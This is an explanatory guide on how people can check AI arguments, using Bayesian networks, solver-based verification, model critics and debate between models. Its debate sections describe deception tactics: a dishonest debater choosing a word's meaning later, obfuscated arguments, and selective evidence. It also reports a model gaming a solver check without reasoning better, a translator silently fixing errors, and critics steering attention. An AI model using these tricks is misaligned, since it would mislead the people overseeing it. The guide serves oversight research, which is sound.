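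The third step takes the most thought. A missing arrow in a dependency graph means only that one claim doesn't cite another, but in a Bayesian network it means that two quantities have no direct influence on each other, which may be false. Ten quantities make 45 pairs, so it helps to start with pairs of evidence for the same claim and ask what could make both pieces wrong at once. That shared cause may not be in the network yet.

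A training problem in *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) shows why it matters to check reasoning that uses probabilities. Sam, an Olympic swimmer, gives two samples for a drug test. About 1% of swimmers take performance-enhancing drugs. The test comes back positive for 95% of athletes who take them and 2% of those who don't. Both of Sam's samples test positive, but a doctor confirms that she was taking an approved medication, M879, that can also trigger a positive result. Officials will ban her if she is at least 98% likely to have cheated.

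| What the officials know | Chance that Sam cheated |
|---|---|
| Sam is a swimmer | 1% |
| The first sample is positive | 32% |
| The second sample is also positive | 96% |
| Sam was taking M879 | 49% |

Without M879 in the network, cheating is the only thing that connects the two results, so two false positives look like an unlikely coincidence. But the medication could have caused both false positives. Anyone who asked what might make both samples wrong would have had a reason to look for something like it.

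We know from the problem that M879 can trigger a positive result, but not how often, so the rate is an input to vary. If 5% of innocent athletes on M879 test positive each time, Sam is 78% likely to have cheated. At 10% the figure is 48%, close to the one in the table, and at 50% it is 4%. The probability depends heavily on a guessed rate, but the verdict stays the same because even if M879 has no effect, the probability is only 96%, which is below the threshold.

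Sam's sport affects the verdict. About 4% of weightlifters take these drugs, so a weightlifter with the same two results and no medication would be 99% likely to have cheated, and would get a ban. A careful official should therefore check the figures for each sport.

Software can do the calculations in these examples exactly, but it can't detect a bad probability or a missing quantity.

### Trials of BARD

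Nicholson and colleagues built BARD, a program that helps people with no background in Bayesian networks to construct one. IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, funded it. Users choose the quantities, draw the arrows between them, fill in the probability tables, try "what-if" scenarios and write a report. They can work alone or in a team. Team members publish their own attempt at each stage, usually under a pseudonym, before they see anyone else's, so that a forceful colleague has less influence.

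Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested the version of BARD for individuals. They gave it to 29 people and gave 30 others a blank Word document with general advice on reasoning about probabilities. Everyone worked on three invented problems, with two and a half hours for each. On the questions that asked for a probability, the BARD users earned 48% of the marks and the others 20%.

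That is a large difference, though BARD users still earned less than half the marks. They also had up to three and a half hours of training, compared with one and a half for the others, so some of their advantage may come from the training. People joined groups according to the dates they signed up for.

A larger trial, *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could solve every problem exactly. Participants worked on three problems over five weeks, and markers scored their reports against a list of correct answers and observations.

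| Problem | Teams' lead over individuals, in standard deviations of the individuals' scores |
|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 1.6 |
| Kernel error | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | 1.4 |

The cyberattack problem is most like the newspaper example because it involves pieces of evidence that depend on one another. The teams' lead was smallest on this problem, but still very large.

The trial can't show how much of the lead came from the networks, since no teams worked without BARD. The researchers think it highly unlikely that teams without it would have done as well. About half the participants in each group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the more confident ones.

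Both trials are good evidence that Bayesian networks help people reason about dependent evidence, but only indirect evidence that the networks help people catch a model's errors. The participants built their own arguments rather than looking for mistakes in other people's. Both trials also used problems that suit Bayesian networks, and in the larger one the problem statements supplied the probabilities. Someone checking an AI's argument about a real company would have to find or estimate them.

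### Rules for deriving one diagram from another

A network can also be a statement to reason from, like a line in a proof. John Wentworth and David Lorell take this approach in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. They start with diagrams that are true of some set of quantities and give rules for deriving other diagrams that must be true as well. Their simplest rule is about chains, such as the one in which the *Courier* copies the *Herald*:

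```
closing ---> Herald ---> Courier

closing <--- Herald ---> Courier
```

The *re-rooting rule* allows anyone who accepts the top diagram to write the bottom one. The reversed arrow means that someone could work out the probabilities by starting from the *Herald*'s report, not that the *Herald* caused the closure. There is still no arrow between the closure and the *Courier*, so the diagrams give a short proof that, for a reader who has seen the *Herald*, the *Courier*'s report is no further evidence about whether the factory is closing.

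The *Frankenstein rule* combines two diagrams that are true of the same quantities. It applies if there is an order of the quantities in which no arrow in either diagram points backwards. A reader can then choose, for each quantity, which diagram to take its incoming arrows from, and the resulting diagram is also true.

Real diagrams are rarely exactly right, so each rule comes with a limit on the error. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, say that a diagram of quantities Y₁ to Yₙ holds to within ε if

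D(P[Y₁, …, Yₙ] ‖ P[Y₁ | parents of Y₁] × … × P[Yₙ | parents of Yₙ]) ≤ ε

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sullivan and Koller used to measure drift. A quantity's parents are the quantities with arrows pointing to it. The formula compares the real probabilities with those the diagram allows. Re-rooting a chain leaves ε unchanged. The Frankenstein rule adds up the errors of the diagrams it combines, much as Adams's theorem adds up uncertainties. A long derivation therefore ends with a stated limit on its total error.

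A diagram with a small average error can still be far off in a particular case. If the *Courier* copies half the time, the chain diagram's divergence is only about 0.05 bits. But when both papers run the story, the diagram puts the chance of a closure at 50%, and the real figure is 60%. The divergence is an average over all cases, including the common ones where neither paper reports anything, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small error in the case a reader cares about.

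Wentworth and Lorell developed the rules to study when two people, or a person and an AI, must share a concept. They define a *natural latent* as a quantity that can be worked out from each observation alone and that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about one observation from the others. Their example is the temperature of a gas, which anyone can measure from any large enough part of the gas. Suppose two people make the same predictions, and each has a hidden quantity that accounts for all the connections between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any natural latent in one person's model is then a function of the other person's hidden quantity. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, and that both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

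People have found mistakes in this line of work. Wentworth and Lorell now mark one of their minor rules, about reordering fully connected quantities, as wrong in general. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a natural latent with some random noise exists, a nearly noiseless one exists that is about as good. They published their own proof that August, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his further attempts with Jeremy Gillen, and a new proof appeared about a year after the failed one.

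The rules are ordinary mathematics, so a formal proof in Lean could prevent mistakes like these. By 2026, people could use the rules to prove theorems with stated error limits, but most published uses were in the theory of concepts. Someone with a practical argument would still need evidence that the starting diagrams are true.

### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement that they can't prove. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make such reasoning precise. They start by treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The same assumption caused trouble with the newspapers, but here it is explicit, and a later argument can overturn it.

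Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for it in 1971, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), more than 20 years before anyone proved it. One simple argument of this kind, for fourth powers, goes as follows:

1. Near m⁴, the gap between one fourth power and the next is about 4m³. A number of that size picked at random therefore has about a 1 in 4m³ chance of being a fourth power.
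2. There are m pairs of positive whole numbers a and b whose larger member is m.
3. If the sums a⁴ + b⁴ hit fourth powers no more often than random numbers do, the expected number of solutions for each m is at most about m ÷ 4m³, or 1/(4m²).
4. Adding this up for every m above 1,000 gives about 1/4,000.

So if a computer search finds no solutions up to 1,000, there are probably none at all. But the same argument for cubes gives about 1/(3m) for each m. These numbers add up to infinity, so the argument implies infinitely many solutions, but there are none. Cubes have algebraic structure that the estimate leaves out, and a proof that uses this structure overrides the estimate.

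Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best estimate. The estimate should improve with each new argument. They set out conditions that a good estimator should meet and show that one simple design is inadequate. Their main open question is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find reasonable without also accepting spurious ones.

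Probabilistic reasoning is hard to check because an argument can mislead through selective evidence even when every claim in it is true. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many of the first million digits of √2 are 7s. With no other information, the natural estimate is 100,000. An arguer then lists 1,000 positions and proves that each has a 7. A simple estimator would count those 1,000 and expect a tenth of the other 999,000 digits to be 7s, for a total of 100,900. But the arguer may have computed all the digits and listed only 7s, in which case the estimate should have stayed at 100,000.

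A model arguing for a conclusion could do the same thing, and a check of each claim would find nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that heuristic arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but that few researchers have tried to formalize their rules. As of 2026 there seems to be no generally accepted estimator, so people still have to judge heuristic arguments for themselves. This approach is therefore further from practical use than Wentworth and Lorell's rules, though it could eventually cover many more kinds of argument.

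### What a calibration record can add

Neither approach checks the probabilities that an argument about the world starts from, but a track record can help with those. A forecaster, human or AI, is *calibrated* if the claims it calls 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. If only 70% of a model's "90%" claims have come true, a reader should lower its figures before using them.

A track record of stated probabilities needs a fair number of cases to be informative. If 100 independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the share that turn out true will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points through luck alone. With 20 claims, the typical difference is about seven points. Claims that tend to fail together provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims. A record on one kind of question may also not carry over to another kind, especially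 a harder one.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without using the evidence well. Someone who gave every rumour of a factory closing a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated if one in five came true, even if they never looked into any of the rumours.

A model's calibration record on single claims doesn't show how those claims depend on each other. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of five premises a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The range is wider when forecasters use words instead of numbers. *Individuals vs. BARD* notes that US intelligence analysts use "very likely" for anything from 80% to 95%. If an analyst knows only that five premises are each very likely, the chance that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

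Recording how whole arguments turned out would help more. A reader could take 100 past arguments with five premises, each rated 90% likely, and count how often all five were true. A count near 59 would suggest that the premises fail independently, while a count near 90 would suggest that they fail together. This works only for claims that eventually prove true or false, so nobody can score a forecast that a policy will be "fair" or a merger "successful" until people agree on what those words mean.

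## Checking claims that rest on sources, vague terms and judgement

Suppose a buyer has ordered 400 pump housings from an invented supplier, Harlan Castings. In early May, the buyer asks a model whether the order will arrive on time. The model answers that it won't, and gives twelve claims:

| | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract requires Harlan to deliver 400 housings by 30 June. | Sourced fact |
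| 2 | Harlan had finished 160 by 1 May. | Sourced fact |
| 3 | It therefore has 240 left to make. | Inference from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | It has averaged 25 a week since March. | Sourced fact |
| 5 | Harlan's managers do not treat this order as a priority. | Judgement |
| 6 | They are therefore unlikely to add a weekend shift. | Inference from 5 |
| 7 | Harlan will keep making about 25 a week. | Estimate, based on 4 and 6 |
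| 8 | It will therefore finish around 7 July. | Inference from 3 and 7 |
| 9 | Finished housings take four days to reach the buyer. | Estimate |
| 10 | Harlan delivered two of its last five orders late. | Sourced fact |
| 11 | Harlan is an unreliable supplier. | Judgement, based on 10 |
| 12 | Harlan will miss the delivery date. | Inference from 8 and 9 |

A *sourced fact* is something a reader can look up, and an *inference* should follow from other claims. An *estimate* puts a figure on something nobody has measured or that hasn't happened yet. A *judgement* depends on somebody's experience or standards. It is often hard to tell these apart from the wording, since claim 5 sounds as factual as claim 4.

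Sorting the claims helps a checker decide where to spend time. Claim 12 doesn't cite claims 10 and 11, so those two can wait. Claim 7 matters most because Harlan would finish on 30 June if it made 28 housings a week instead of 25, and the model's main reason for ruling that out is a judgement about managers it has never dealt with.

### A check for each kind of claim

A reader checks a sourced fact by opening the source and finding the passage. The source may not exist, or may not support the claim as worded. For example, the 160 in Harlan's progress report might be the number of housings *cast*, all of which still need machining. The source may also be poor, for instance if claim 10 comes from a competitor's website.

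Software can help find invented sources. The organizers of a large AI conference used such a tool on 100 randomly chosen AI-written reviews, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But a real source may still not support the claim, so somebody has to read the source.

This check is needed even when the conclusion is correct. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), two security experts audited AI explanations of software vulnerabilities. They marked separately whether the verdict was right, whether the outside facts cited were accurate, and whether the reasoning came from the code the model was given. An explanation could therefore reach the right verdict but cite inaccurate facts and use reasoning that didn't come from the code.

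To test an inference, a checker can ask how the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Claim 3 would be false if some of the 160 housings failed inspection. Claim 6 could be false if the contract had a heavy penalty for lateness, because managers who don't care about the order might still add a shift to avoid it. Each answer exposes an unstated premise, which the checker can add to the list and check like any other claim.

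Estimates need a range so the checker can see whether the conclusion holds at both ends. Here it no longer holds if the estimate rises from 25 housings a week to 28.

A vague term needs a fixed meaning before anyone checks the claim. "Delivery" could mean the day the housings leave Harlan's factory or the day they reach the buyer. In the first case, Harlan has 60 days from 1 May and needs to make 28 a week. In the second, it has to finish by 26 June and needs to make 30 a week. The claim should be reworded so that two people would score it the same way afterwards, such as "all 400 housings are in the buyer's warehouse by the end of 30 June".

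Judgements are the hardest claims to check, and often the best a reader can do is ask a second expert. The expert should see the evidence for claim 5 but not the model's opinion, and should give reasons. If the expert and the model disagree, the reasons may reveal a fact that somebody can look up. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both opinions come from the same rumour.

### Translating prose into logic

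Some systems, including ReasonDiag, check inferences automatically by translating each step into logical formulas for a solver. The system gives the solver the step's premises and the negation of its conclusion. If these can't all be true together, the conclusion follows from the premises.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, built such a system for reasoning outside mathematics and code. When a step doesn't follow from what came before, a language model looks for premises that would support it, in the question, in a source document or in common sense. In their example, a model works out whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

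| Step | Premise that the system adds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | The document |
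| Charlie qualifies. | None | |

VeriCoT rejects a step if it contradicts earlier statements, if VeriCoT finds no suitable premise for it, or if VeriCoT can't translate it. The first two cases are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about age, but that premise only sets an upper limit of 18. Someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so by their own definitions the step is unsupported, not contradictory.

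They tested the system on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Problems | Arguments that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |

Passing the check was good evidence that an answer to a puzzle was right, but almost no evidence that an answer to a biomedical question was. Most of the biomedical arguments failed, and four in five of those still had the right answer. Some may have reached it by bad reasoning, which a check like this should reject, but we can't tell from the table how many did.

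When Feng and colleagues sent failed arguments back to the model with the reasons they failed, the share that passed rose by about 12 percentage points on average, but the answers barely improved. When they gave the model only the solver's objections, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on the biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax law, and fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning. If a step scores too low, the model goes back and rewrites it. In tests with seven models on eight sets of problems, this improved 133 of 168 measurements. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. But on one set of logic questions, that model's accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, even though the share of its steps that failed the check also fell, from 46% to 16%. A model can evidently learn to pass the solver's check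 without reasoning any better.

### The premise nobody tested

Most of the Harlan argument would pass a solver's check. Claim 3 is a subtraction, and claim 8 follows from claims 3 and 7. To support claim 7, a system like VeriCoT might add the premise "Harlan will not change its pace". The claim would then pass, although the buyer and Harlan disagree about exactly that premise. The first step about Charlie passes in the same way. Its added premise is identical to the step, so the solver confirms only that a statement follows from itself.

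Feng and colleagues have a second model judge whether each premise is acceptable, and Hu and colleagues include a similar judgement in their score. In tax law, the second model accepted 84% of the common-sense premises. That figure is one model's assessment of another's assumptions, and Feng and colleagues concede that their system can't guarantee the premises are correct. The system is more useful for listing the premises, because a person can read a short list of assumptions much faster than a long argument.

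The solver also tests only the translation of the prose. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed comparison sign. Suppose the buyer wants to know if Harlan can make more than 28 housings a week, and the translator writes "fewer than 28". Each condition can be met by some number, so a solver that tests only whether a condition can be met will give the same answer for both. A score based on that answer alone can't be used to distinguish the good translation from the bad one.

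Mistranslations may also be most common where the reasoning is wrong. Experts who reviewed *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the Lean version wouldn't compile until the system corrected it, although the system was instructed to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Correcting an error silently is worse than producing no translation, because it hides a mistake that the checker should report.

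Researchers have tried several ways of testing the translation itself:

- **Translating more than once.** *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates each requirement for a medical device several times. If the formulas differ, the wording may be ambiguous. Repeated translation could reveal that "delivery" has two meanings.
- **Making a round trip.** *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) goes back and forth between prose and logic and has a solver decide whether the formulas are equivalent.
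- **Listing the possible readings.** *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives readings of a sentence by linguistic rules and certifies a formula if it is equivalent to one of them. It can also abstain. It assumes that every reading it derives is a legitimate one, and the reading it certifies may not be the one the writer meant.

These checks can all miss a misunderstanding that every translation shares. A translator may also turn "deliver" into a symbol without defining it. The solver can then reason correctly about deliveries even though nobody has decided what counts as one.

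### Argument maps

An *argument map* shows the reasons for and against a claim, including reasons that no solver can test. In the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew charts of the evidence in trials. He used symbols for different kinds of evidence and linked each item by a line to what it was meant to prove. A lawyer could see from a chart which facts rested on a single witness and where the other side had offered an explanation.

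The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a simpler scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). It separates the facts behind a claim from the *warrant*, the general rule that connects them to the claim. Here is claim 7 in Toulmin's terms:

```
Facts      Harlan has averaged 25 a week since March.
Warrant    A factory usually keeps its pace on an order it has started.
Backing    Harlan's output on earlier orders.
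Qualifier  Probably.
Rebuttal   Unless it adds a weekend shift.
Claim      Harlan will keep making about 25 a week.
```

The warrant and the rebuttal are the useful parts of this map, because in prose the warrant is usually unstated and the rebuttal is often hard to find. A buyer who reads the map knows to check how Harlan's pace changed on earlier orders as their deadlines approached.

*Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* reports that modern argument maps use coloured boxes for claims, reasons and rebuttals, and that large maps are awkward to edit on paper. An argument map is a better choice than a dependency graph when people disagree about the conclusion, because dependency graphs normally show only support.

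There is some evidence that mapping arguments improves people's reasoning. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar where students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers. The students' scores on the logical reasoning part of the American law school admission test improved substantially more than those of a comparison group.

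Students weren't assigned to the seminar at random, so those who joined may have been keener to improve. They also had weekly individual feedback, which could account for some of the gain. The students drew the maps themselves, and someone who only reads a model's map misses most of that practice. That reader may overlook a missing rebuttal as easily as a missing arrow in a dependency graph.

### Models that criticize other models

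A reader can also ask another model to look for flaws. The best-known early system for this was OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained CriticGPT on the contractors' ratings of critiques of that code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

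CriticGPT also reported nonexistent or trivial bugs far more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms, so a longer list of objections isn't necessarily a better review.

In another test, they ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a criticism, second reviewers lowered the rating of flawless answers about as much only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Most of its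 criticisms of these answers did not lead to a large change in rating.

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts fewer false alarms ahead of catching every bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

(chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

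Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a correct comment would save two hours, it is worth making if it has at least about a 21% chance of being right. If it would save only 20 minutes, it needs at least a 75% chance. A critic of the Harlan report should therefore mention a doubtful objection to claim 7, where a correct comment would save more time, but not to claim 11.

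The reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. The same probably applies to written reports, where a critic without the contract or the progress reports can judge only whether the argument sounds right.

At OpenAI, code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of quality, since people sometimes accept bad advice and ignore good advice. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

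A critic that writes only true things can still mislead people by drawing their attention away from something else. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs of this from a feasibility study, in which a detailed AI critique influenced which issues human supervisors looked at. As a simple precaution, readers can write down their own doubts before opening the model's list.

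### Debate between models

If a critic can invent flaws, whoever made the argument should have a chance to answer. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed training two equally capable AI systems to argue for different answers while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Prover-verifier games also use a weaker judge, but the judge scores a finished solution and nobody replies to it.

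The judge of a debate between AI models doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model defends a large change to a program. Its opponent says a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the opponent objects to one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

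As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that a person could check in full may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own calculation is short. The debaters therefore have to narrow the dispute like this, picking a path through the argument.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and found several ways to cheat. One was to use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. A debater might say that Harlan will "deliver" by 30 June, then claim to have meant whichever sense of the word was easier to defend. Their remedy, *cross-examination*, is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy can't tailor its answer because it doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

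### Obfuscated arguments

They found no remedy for another trick. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can efficiently find the step where it goes wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
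2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. So it is prime.

A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that claim 1 or claim 2 is false, but would have to factor the number to be sure which. If the honest debater picks one, the dishonest debater splits the range it covers into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.

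A judge might well distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano give a more general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer is wrong, asserts it, and argues that the answer follows from it. If they do this ten times, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 1 in 1,000. More likely, several are plausible but false, so the debater can build on them, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

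Random checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Honest arguments on the physics questions were also long and could fail because of one error, so the judge couldn't reject an argument for those reasons alone.

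Suppose, similarly, that a model argues that a machine with 300 parts from different suppliers will be ready on time because each part will arrive on time. An experienced buyer may know that at least one part nearly always arrives late, but not which one it will be. Any one claim the buyer picks out will probably turn out to be true.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the mistake. One model, the *prover*, makes the argument. The other, the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities:

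1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns points for agreeing with it.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the original question, which settles the bet.
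4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the end, a human judgement settles the last bet.

One example is the argument that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator runs the quick test and puts the chance that the number is prime at almost zero, so the prover earns almost nothing in step 1. The prover then splits the possible factors, up to the square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true.

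The prover can now pick a range and bet that 90% is too low. If all ten ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. The flaw is still hidden, but the prover's average gain from hiding it is now zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things. An honest prover with a suitable argument can earn a certain minimum reward against any estimator. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to roughly what it deserves for its share of correct answers. The proof needs several assumptions:

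- **The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument.** If it merely has a good intuition about the whole question, it may not be able to break the question down into claims it is sure of.
- **The argument is stable.** Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion then has at most a chance ρε of changing.
- **The people who settle the last bets are right.** A systematic human error would reward the wrong answers.
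- **Training finds the right strategies.** The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the method it uses to construct one needs the true answers and couldn't be run in practice.

Stability is the main restriction. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its premises has a ρ of 10, which is the worst case in Adams's theorem.

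A high ρ makes training slow, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks with every level of the debate. Over three levels, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ³, so a ρ of 10 takes about 16 times as many as a ρ of 4. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit because they usually need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

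If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a true conclusion. This is safer than accepting a false one, but some correct arguments will never be accepted. The guarantee also covers the average over many questions, so a judge can't use it to tell whether the answer to a particular question is right. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

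An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem is about an idealized game, and the researchers describe how to bring its ideas into training experiments as the central practical question.

### Experiments with human judges

The largest recent experiment used ordinary debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements of claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the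 comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, whether right or wrong.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but the judges began below chance (50%) because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than chance. The researchers produced the votes by regrouping judgements they had already collected, so the votes are not a separate test.

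*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study on COVID-19, found a similar pattern. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% when two models argued opposite sides (debate) and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% when one model argued for a single answer (consultancy). A single persuasive model can therefore leave people less accurate than they were without help, which is a reason to ask for the opposing case whenever a model argues for a conclusion.

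Debate was much less reliable with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, members in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did help panels of seven different judges, which improved from 58% to 64%.

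Discussion didn't make people more accurate. Groups were right 63% of the time after reading a debate and 62% after talking it over. A buyer who wants several opinions on whether Harlan's managers will add a shift may do just as well by collecting them separately and counting the votes.

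## Choosing a format and testing the check

Most arguments mix calculation, evidence and judgement. The best format depends on what the argument contains, who will read it, how much time they have and how much harm an error would do.

| What the argument contains | Who will read it | Cost of an error | Reading time | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short calculation | Anyone | Low | Minutes | Ordinary prose, one step at a time |
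| Long reasoning in words | Someone who knows the subject | Moderate or high | Hours | Numbered steps that name their premises |
| Mathematics or exact rules | Someone who can read the formal statement | High | Too little to read the proof | Formal proof |
| Many branches that share premises | A newcomer, or a team dividing the work | Moderate or high | An hour or more | Numbered steps with a dependency graph |
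| Uncertain evidence from related sources | Someone able to question the probabilities | High | Hours | Bayesian network |
| Disputed judgements | People who disagree | High | Hours | Argument map, or a debate between models |

Prose is enough for a short calculation because redoing it takes less time than setting up another format. Numbered steps take longer to write, but they let the reader judge each claim from the few lines it cites. A graph shows how far an error would spread but not whether a step is right, so it belongs beside the numbered steps.

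A formal proof makes sense when the argument is too long to read or a single error would have serious consequences. It makes less sense if the statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, because somebody has to read those. A Bayesian network is worth building when several pieces of evidence might share a source. An argument map is useful when informed people disagree, because it has room for objections.

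If an error would do a lot of damage and nobody has time to check the reasoning, a better layout won't help much. It is safer to delay the decision or choose an action that can be undone.

### Arguments with formal and informal parts

Suppose the manager of an invented town's reservoir asks a model whether the town can get through a 120-day dry season without restricting water use. The model answers that it can:

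1. The reservoir holds 9 million cubic metres on 1 June.
2. The town will use 60,000 cubic metres a day, and streams will bring in 20,000.
3. After 120 days, 4.2 million cubic metres will be left.
4. A reserve of 4 million is enough.
5. The town therefore doesn't need restrictions.

The numbered steps set out the argument, and each gets the check that suits it. The manager checks claim 1 against the reservoir survey. Claim 2 needs a small Bayesian network, because hot weather both raises demand and dries up the streams. If the town used 70,000 a day and the streams brought in 10,000, only 1.8 million would be left. A computer can check step 3, and if the real calculation had hundreds of rules about pumps and sluices, a formal proof might be worth having. Claim 4 is a judgement about risk, so the manager could map the objections of farmers and the fire service.

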